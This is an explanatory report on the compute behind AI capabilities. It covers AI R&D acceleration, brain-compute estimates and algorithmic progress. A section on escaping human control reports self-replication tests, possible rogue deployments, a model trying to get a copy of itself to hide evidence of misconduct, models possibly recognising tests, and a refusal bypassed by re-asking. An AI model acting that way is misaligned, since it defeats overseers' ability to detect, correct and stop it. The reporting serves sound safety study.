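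Models do worse when a task calls for judgement and no program can check the answer. In November METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that benchmarks in general exaggerate what AI can do, because tests that a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real research. OpenAI's figures are consistent with his view of what AI can do now, but they also show success on the longer tasks almost tripling in seven months.

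A model can speed up research considerably without being able to do all of it. Anthropic's warning threshold for this danger is AI that lets the company make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that in August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) METR then examined the company's data for 11 weeks and found that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, but most of the reasoning for that number is redacted.

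In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it, according to a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The evidence doesn't quite settle the matter, because the confidence interval includes values well below two, and METR's estimate covers only "well specified tasks", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, its AI is still an assistant. Anthropic's McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions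 to training by itself, ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted a more careful comparison, randomly assigning people to one of two Claude models and giving them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI, and its task had a single, easily measured goal.

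METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, but automated research is still expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher's use of AI agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day, and use by the heaviest tenth of users would have cost $23,000 or more each. Repeating this kind of research would take far more compute than carrying out one attack, even before counting the experiments.

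### Escaping human control

An AI that people could no longer stop would need many abilities at once. It would have to act without its operators noticing, copy itself to machines they don't control, pay for those machines, and keep going when people tried to shut it down. Evaluators have tested AI systems for some of these abilities.

AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests the steps of self-replication. The best models of early 2025 could rent computers from cloud companies and copy a model's parameters out of simple, poorly secured systems. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI tested the steps separately and in controlled conditions, so a high score would not have meant that a model could replicate in the real world. The tested models are old by late 2026, and Mythos Preview's results on the simulated networks suggest that newer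 ones would do better, at least at breaking into systems.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run by themselves without people knowing. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going after people find it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not keep going, because OpenAI found and contained them.

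A model that visibly misbehaves may be less worrying than one that appears to behave well. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company that catches such attempts would probably also notice a more serious one. But it warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. A few months later, OpenAI set up decoy targets in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better at respecting limits. That may well be true, but the test alone can't rule out the explanation METR warned about, that the model recognised it was being tested.

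METR still thinks the danger from present models is limited more by their abilities than by their intentions. On the published evidence, existing compute has produced some of the skills an uncontrollable AI would need, but no system that could use them together against determined opposition.

### How little compute do these abilities take?

The best evidence that dangerous skills don't require the largest training runs comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on its cybersecurity tests. It put the open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In the table, which draws on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a network run is one attempt at a simulated network using up to 100 million tokens,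 and its cost is based on the developer's advertised prices.

| | Similar to, on single-skill tasks | Similar to, on The Last Ones | Price of a network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | about $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | – | – | about $85 |

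The gap is larger on the network than on the single-skill tasks. AISI gives the network less weight because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost its way in a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. None of the closed models in the table could finish The Last Ones. AISI warns that the comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM 5.3 has since built browser attacks, which shows that the open models have kept improving.

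How much compute did the open models take to train? The rule from the start of the report gives a rough idea. Suppose such a model has 50 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, about a third more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and twice as much text. Its pretraining would then take

6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which the 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis could supply in a little over a day. The sizes are assumptions, and reinforcement learning would add to the total. Even with ten times as much compute, the model would have taken less than a fifth of what went into Grok 4.

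These models may have needed less compute because others came first. A later developer can read published work and train a model partly on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The smaller model's total doesn't include the compute used for the larger one. So the estimate shows how little compute a later developer may need to reach an ability, but the first developer to reach it may have needed much more.

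Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would use about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process the 100 million tokens of a network run, so the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3 would cover more than 400,000 such runs. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do the arithmetic for one run in about five hours. The job would actually need at least nine H100s, because each has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and it would probably run less efficiently. Anyone with the parameters and a few chips can make an attempt, and can also undo any training that makes the model refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and AISI got past this just by asking again.

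Among OpenAI's closed models, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has published no training compute figure for either model, but Epoch AI argued for this conclusion in September 2025. The likely reason is that GPT-4.5 was a very large model that owed most of its ability to pretraining. OpenAI had meanwhile found, with o1, that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems could greatly improve a model using a small fraction of its pretraining compute.

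Smaller models are better suited to this kind of training. The compute needed for each attempt at a problem is proportional to the number of active parameters, so a model with a fifth as many can make five times as many attempts on the same hardware. A smaller model is also quicker to experiment with and cheaper to offer to customers. Giving a model as large as GPT-4.5 the same amount of practice would have taken more chips or more time. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium in biology but treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, so it took stronger precautions with the model that had probably used less training compute.

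Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last. Developers could increase reinforcement learning many times over at little cost while it was a small part of training, but once it rivals pretraining, each further increase is expensive. With GPT-5, some of the cost also moved from training to use, because a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and OpenAI pays for them on every question.

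## What does the human brain show about the compute needed?

The human brain is the one working example that supports the better-methods claim. It can learn to do science on about 20 watts. Researchers call it an existence proof, a demonstration that something is possible. If they knew how much computation the brain does, they would know roughly how much hardware would be enough for an AI that thinks as well, given the right software.

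*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the estimate that Byrnes and other writers in this debate start from. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He compares estimating the compute needed to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. A builder can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the job of the steel, but not how few a cleverer design would need.

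### Counting synapses and spikes

Brain cells called neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike crosses to other neurons at junctions called synapses, where it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasons that what happens inside a cell affects thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a computer model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. His main method multiplies three numbers:

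synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which is slower than many earlier estimates assumed. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to work out the effect of one spike at one synapse, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The low and high ends are then

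10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The same range also allows for modelling what makes each neuron fire. Divided among roughly 10¹¹ neurons, it gives each one between 100 and a million FLOP/s. The upper figure would be enough for a detailed model of the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

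The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly how synapses change with experience. Carlsmith guesses that it fits within the same range, partly because some of the changes happen slowly. He makes a similar guess about the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells. These may be important for thinking, but most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, so modeling them would probably take little compute.

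The result could still be far too low. One research group needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and using such a network for every neuron might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. The result could also be too high, since neurons are noisy and many seem to do overlapping work. Carlsmith therefore tried other methods, and the table compares their results.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
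| Synapses and spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina as a detector of edges and motion, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image-recognition program as a stand-in for part of the visual cortex, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparison of the brain's internal communication with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Most ordinary FLOP/s that 20 watts could power under the laws of physics | about 7 × 10²¹ |

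The visual cortex row shows how uncertain these estimates are. An image-recognition program called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that speed. Carlsmith's middle estimate assumes that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and that people use between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain for this task, assumptions he calls "very made-up". Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

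The figure in the last row comes from a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing information. The figure isn't a strict upper limit, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOP, but several of his experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The lower figure is about the peak speed of one H100, and the higher is about that of the whole Colossus 2 site.

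In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith says that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His numbers also assume a computer with all the memory it needs and links fast enough to keep every part in use, so they don't show on their own that a particular machine could run a mind.

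### Twenty years of learning

So far the figures cover only running a brain. To compare a brain with the training of an AI, count everything it computes while growing up. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at the central estimate the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis, at 40% of its peak speed, performs about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The table shows how long the cluster would take to do as much computation as a brain does in 20 years.

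| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Total in 20 years (FLOP) | Time on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | about 80 seconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | about 2 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 9 days |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ | about 250 years |

OpenAI used about 30 times the central total to train GPT-4, and xAI used about 800 times as much to train Grok 4. Grok 4's training compute was about eight times the total at the top of the synapse-and-spike range. If training a model is comparable to a person growing up, developers passed the human total some time ago. Their models still can't do everything a capable person can, so they would be lacking something other than compute.

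The comparison could be misleading for two reasons. First, Carlsmith's range could be several orders of magnitude too low. In the last row of the table, the world's 40 million H100-equivalents would need more than a year to do the work. Second, a newborn's brain isn't a blank network, because evolution has already shaped it. Carlsmith left the calculation of training compute to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used his numbers to forecast when AI would match people.

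Brains and current AI differ most in how much computation they need for learning relative to working. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that a 20-year-old engineer's brain has used about 20 times as much computation growing up as it uses in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy has suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms differ. If AI reached the human ratio and could run on one gaming PC, people could also train it on ordinary hardware that no government could trace.

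### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes reaches his 75% chance for a single RTX 4090 by arguing for lower numbers than Carlsmith's. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses, because the higher count seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk, and he thinks 0.1 spikes a second fits the evidence better than 1. He also thinks 1 FLOP per spike is plenty, since one model of a neuron that he finds plausible needs little more than simple logic. These changes lower the estimate to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

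He would then reduce the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he says he isn't justifying that number. He reasons that imitating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop does vastly more work if it multiplies two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than if it multiplies them directly.

Byrnes later added a real example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using software that imitated the console just well enough.

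Byrnes's cautious upper limit is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is below the card's peak speed. The console example supports him only if someone already understands the brain's algorithm well enough to know what a program can leave out. The programmers who imitated the console could learn this by looking up how it worked.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 100,000 gigabytes, and the card has 24. Byrnes thinks that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the sort of knowledge a language model has. GPT-3 might compress to 100 gigabytes and probably holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person, so that tenth would hold about 1 gigabyte and the whole cortex about 10. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also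 end up with about 10 gigabytes. The card could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

One reader objected in a comment on the essay that this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. The argument depends on a 2022 language model already storing everything that human-level language requires, and whether it does is the hardest part of the question.

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected himself on two points. He raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100 because Kim Peek reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and those alone might take 3 gigabytes or considerably more. He also said he had confused the information a brain uses with the space it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up.

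Byrnes kept his 75%, saying that he had already allowed for errors of this size, but the first correction looks more serious than that. A brain that held 100 gigabytes would need four times the card's memory, and even a card with enough memory, reading at the same speed, could read all of it only ten times a second. The PC could keep the rest in its ordinary memory, but the card reads ordinary memory much more slowly. Byrnes could still be right if people use only a small part of what they know at any moment. He thinks they do, and the fact that people sometimes need a hint to remember something is some evidence for this.

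Byrnes also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, and will use brute-force computation instead. He also worries that his whole memory argument is confused and that an AGI will need tens of thousands of gigabytes after all.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, thinks the memory requirement is that large. In *Brain Efficiency*, he says one graphics chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow speed, but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips. Those chips could run about 1,000 copies of it at once, because a chip can fetch each parameter from memory once and use it for many copies. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay estimated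 almost the same number, 960 data-centre chips, and priced the system at perhaps $50 million.

Cannell's main objection to compressing the brain's memory is that compressed information takes more computation to use. Byrnes replies that, if so, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact model like GPT-3. He roughly estimates that it gets about a tenth as much. But his estimate relies on the strong assumption that one pass through GPT-3 is comparable to a human thought lasting a third of a second.

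The disagreement matters mainly for who could run such an AI. Millions of people could buy a gaming PC, while 1,000 data-centre chips would be within reach of a well-funded company. The disagreement matters much less for whether the world has enough hardware, since 1,000 H100s would be 1/40,000 of the existing stock, and on Cannell's view each would still run about one copy of the AI.

### How far below the brain could a program go?

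Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, thinks human-level AI would need far less computing power than a gaming PC has. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run human-level thought on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

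Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, which he doubts can hold enough knowledge to do what people do. The chip is also too slow to make up for the missing knowledge by working things out from scratch each time.

Vision is another problem for a 286. A critic in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* considers what it would take for the chip to catch a ball, using greyscale images of 320 by 240 pixels and the fastest version of the chip, which runs at 12.5 megahertz. At 30 images a second, the chip would have about five clock cycles for each of the 76,800 pixels in an image, enough for only one or two simple instructions. A program could process fewer images or only part of each, and Yudkowsky did allow that the system might have poorer motor control.

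This is less of a problem for the 1995 computer, which was several times faster. But it usually had no more than 16 megabytes of memory, hundreds of times less than Byrnes's original guess of 10 gigabytes. So Yudkowsky's claim can be true only if almost everything a person knows is unnecessary, or if it can be compressed far better than anyone has managed.

The claim rests on Yudkowsky's belief that the brain is badly inefficient, which Cannell disputes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy that any device of its size would need for the same operations. That is a good reason to doubt that hardware will soon do much more computation per watt. But it doesn't show whether a different program could do the same thinking in fewer operations, because an efficient machine can run a wasteful program. Cannell accepts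 that the brain is poorly suited to multiplying large numbers.

The human brain can be very inefficient at a particular task, such as chess. Byrnes cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that a program can beat any human at chess with far less than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked the comparison and found it plausible, because he thinks such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. People once thought that chess required their whole intelligence. Christiano expects science to make better use of the human brain than chess does, but says nobody knows how much better.

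### Why do people need so few words?

People learn language from far fewer words than AI models do. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words over a long life, assuming five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. A child who took in 20,000 words a day would reach 100 million in about 14 years. BabyLM, a project that trains language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters, uses about that many. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 1,000 times Cannell's lifetime figure and 100,000 times the child's.

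Some of that text goes towards learning facts, and any good language model knows far more of them than any person does. The gap between models and people in words per unit of intelligence is therefore smaller than these totals suggest. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern adds that networks often do about as well as people in narrower comparisons, such as training on BabyLM and other child-sized datasets or learning an unknown language from a single book. GPT-3 could memorise whole pages after training on them once, which hardly anyone can do.

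The evidence from board games is weaker than Cannell's figures suggest. He says that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, matched human champions after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional might play in ten years. But he bases this on 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, not the 4 million he gives. At his rate of about 100 positions a game, that is 4 million games. Carlsmith gives a figure of about 5 million for AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. On those numbers, the programs needed at least 100 times as much practice as a professional.

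A popular explanation for the gap is that children take in enormous amounts of data through their eyes and ears. Gwern replies that most of this data is repetitive, and that people born blind or deaf often have normal general intelligence. He is also unconvinced that children choose better lessons than a model gets, since they may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Three other explanations deserve a closer look because each has a different consequence for compute.

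#### Evolution did the training

If evolution did most of the learning, the two hours on the Memphis cluster leave out nearly all of the real training compute. But the size of the human genome limits how much learning evolution could have passed on. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size. That is far too little to specify the strength of every synapse in a finished network.

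Animals can be born with some ready-made skills. Some prey animals walk within hours of birth, but a human baby needs more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. Gwern notes that researchers have looked for major genetic changes that made human brains special but found none, and that the human brain increasingly looks like a larger version of other primates' brains.

So evolution probably supplied the design for a learner, which then learned most of the rest. Even a short set of instructions can take an immense search to discover, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the important parts by trial and error. The size of the genome is consistent with his view but doesn't prove it.

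#### A very large network, trained briefly

The brain has at least 100 times as many synapses as DeepSeek-V3 has parameters, and larger networks usually learn more from each example. Byrnes reports an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that people may die long before their brains have had the right amount of training. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, for example, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should be trained on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take almost 13 million years at five tokens a second.

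If the Chinchilla formula holds this far outside the range of its data, making a network larger can't make it learn this quickly with standard training. Even an infinitely large network would still have the error that comes from limited text. For 130 million tokens (about 100 million words), that error is between 2.2 and 2.7, depending on which of the three sets of constants is used. By comparison, Chinchilla's total reducible error was at most 0.25.

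The explanation may still be right, for two reasons. First, as Gwern points out, even very small language models predict the next token better than people do, so a child may become intelligent while remaining very bad at the task the formula measures. Second, the formula describes ordinary training, and Gwern proposes a different kind.

Gwern's idea starts from an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network memorised the answers to a set of arithmetic problems but failed on new ones. When researchers kept training it long after that, it sometimes began to solve the new problems too, because it had found a general procedure. Gwern suspects that today's large models mostly stay in the memorising stage. He would train a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on a small, very varied collection of text, alternating between large and small changes to its parameters.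 The large changes would repeatedly push the network away from solutions that depend on memory.

Gwern thinks brains may learn in a similar way, which would explain why people forget so much and why children seem to develop in spurts. He calls the proposal speculative. He cites as evidence 2025 work by Kim and colleagues and a project called NanoGPT Slowrun. Both got more out of limited text by using larger models, many passes over the same data and strong measures against memorising, though their models had far fewer than 100 trillion parameters.

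The hardware for a real test already exists. One pass over 130 million tokens would take

6 × 100 trillion × 130 million ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP,

about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. A hundred passes would take less than half of GPT-4's. Gwern warns that the steps would have to follow one another, so that a huge cluster wouldn't speed them up much, and that finding a recipe that works could cost far more than the final run.

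#### A better learning rule

The brain might also change its synapses by a better rule than backpropagation, which developers use to work out how much each parameter contributed to an error. If so, a single discovery might give AI much of the brain's efficiency without a larger network.

Gwern finds this unlikely. Since 1949, researchers have proposed learning rules that neurons could plausibly follow, and by his account none has clearly beaten backpropagation. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as wondering whether GPT-4 has "a much better learning algorithm than us". Byrnes disagrees. He thinks the cortex learns very differently from a transformer, and that people outperform AI mainly at working out how to do things nobody has taught them. Seventy-five years of failed attempts are evidence against a simple replacement for backpropagation, but the brain could still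 combine several rules with a structure nobody has copied.

### What does the example prove?

Some computers have matched some estimates of the brain's computing power for years. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's entire synapse-and-spike range, but nobody had the software to run a human-level mind on it. The brain was equally good evidence that human-level intelligence is possible in 1950, when no computer came close to its computing power, so it can't be used to predict when the software will arrive.

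The human brain is also weak evidence about whether today's transformers would reach human ability with more chips, because the brain might depend on something that transformers lack at any size.

People already break into computers, design pathogens and do AI research, so the human brain proves that a system with its computing power can do those things. It does not prove that such a system could overpower the rest of humanity, which no single person can do, or be superintelligent, which no human brain is.

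An AI could have an advantage in numbers instead. At Carlsmith's central figure, all the AI chips of late 2026 running at peak speed would match about 40 million brains, and copies of one trained model could run on all of them. The number falls to 400,000 at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain and to 40 at 10²¹. Forty million skilled workers who never sleep and can share whatever one of them learns might well be able to overpower human control, but 40 almost certainly could not by numbers alone.

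## How fast is the compute needed for a given ability falling?

We can't tell from the brain when developers will find a better method, but the history of AI shows how quickly they have been finding smaller improvements. Published estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a fixed ability is falling range from a factor of about 1.6 a year to a factor of 60. At the fastest rate, the compute needed falls to a hundredth in little more than a year, and at the slowest, in about ten years.

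Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, though it includes gains from better training data as well as better methods. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, or use the same amount to train a model that would have needed three times as much a year earlier. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the reference year has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

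### Ways to measure it

One way to measure the fall is to train newer networks until they match an older one and count the FLOP each needs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) does this with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test pictures. To match that score, GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so the overall saving was only about fourfold. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet at half the compute each, which made it 44 times as efficient. Over seven years, that is an average efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year.

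The answer depends heavily on the performance target. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold reduction in compute instead of a 44-fold one. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains that later methods look unimportant when an old network could reach the target with a little more compute, and enormously important when it would need almost unlimited compute. The paper found that the choice of target could change the measured pace by about a factor of ten.

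Researchers can avoid choosing a target by fitting a scaling law that includes the date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token of text become more useful over time:

L = A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since the reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. They dropped E, the error of a perfect predictor, because they couldn't estimate it well from their data. Suppose the fit shows that a network of fixed size becomes equivalent to one twice as large every 24 months, and a fixed amount of text to twice as much every 12 months. After 24 months the same run has 2 × 4 = 8 times the effective compute, which is three doublings, or one every eight months.

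The real result was close to this invented one. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's error in predicting standard collections of text. They measured only pretraining, and found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which is usually rounded to 3.

The third method is to find the model that took the least compute to train at each level of ability. Suppose the first model to score 40 on some test took 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024, and a model that took 10²⁴ matched it a year later. The compute needed for a score of 40 then fell tenfold in a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each score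 on a combined index of tests, it drew a line through the models that took the least compute. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the lines the author trusted more fell 60-fold.

Such trend lines often rest on a handful of models, so two unusual ones can badly distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives this example in a later overview for Epoch AI and doubts that it shows real progress. Grok 4 may just have been an inefficient way to reach that level. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to read too much into the comparatively little compute that Anthropic's 2026 models took.

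A study from December 2025 combines parts of these methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one ability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had used the same methods and data at several sizes, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and matching that gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

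The estimate of a factor of 6 a year is very uncertain because k is uncertain. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4 a year, but Llama 3.1 has a k of only 0.12 and gives a factor of 20. A lower k gives a higher estimate because, if compute seems to help less, more of the observed improvement has to come from something else. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

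| Study | What it measured | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, the decade to 2022 | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | about 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, leading models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 for the next year |

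### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure covers any way of matching a level that some model has already reached, including training on a larger model's outputs, which takes little compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained that way. The 2024 study's data end before reasoning models existed.

Reviewers of the evidence disagree about the overall rate. In the Epoch AI overview, Ho guesses that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5. He is mainly interested in the compute needed to run a model, and the estimate that measures this directly is 3.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, taken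 from a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments losing their ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60.

Except for the work on AlexNet, all these estimates come from models that companies happened to build, not from experiments. The 2024 study wrongly assumes that all developers' methods in a given year are equally good. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the methods' effect is attributed to compute, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if the best methods belong to developers who are short of compute. Parker Whitfill, who raised this problem of selection bias, argued that the 2024 estimate might be as much as nine times too high. Ho calls that "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper. He still thinks a fall of several times a year is about right, partly because simple comparisons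 support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, which implies a fall of 2 to 5 times a year.

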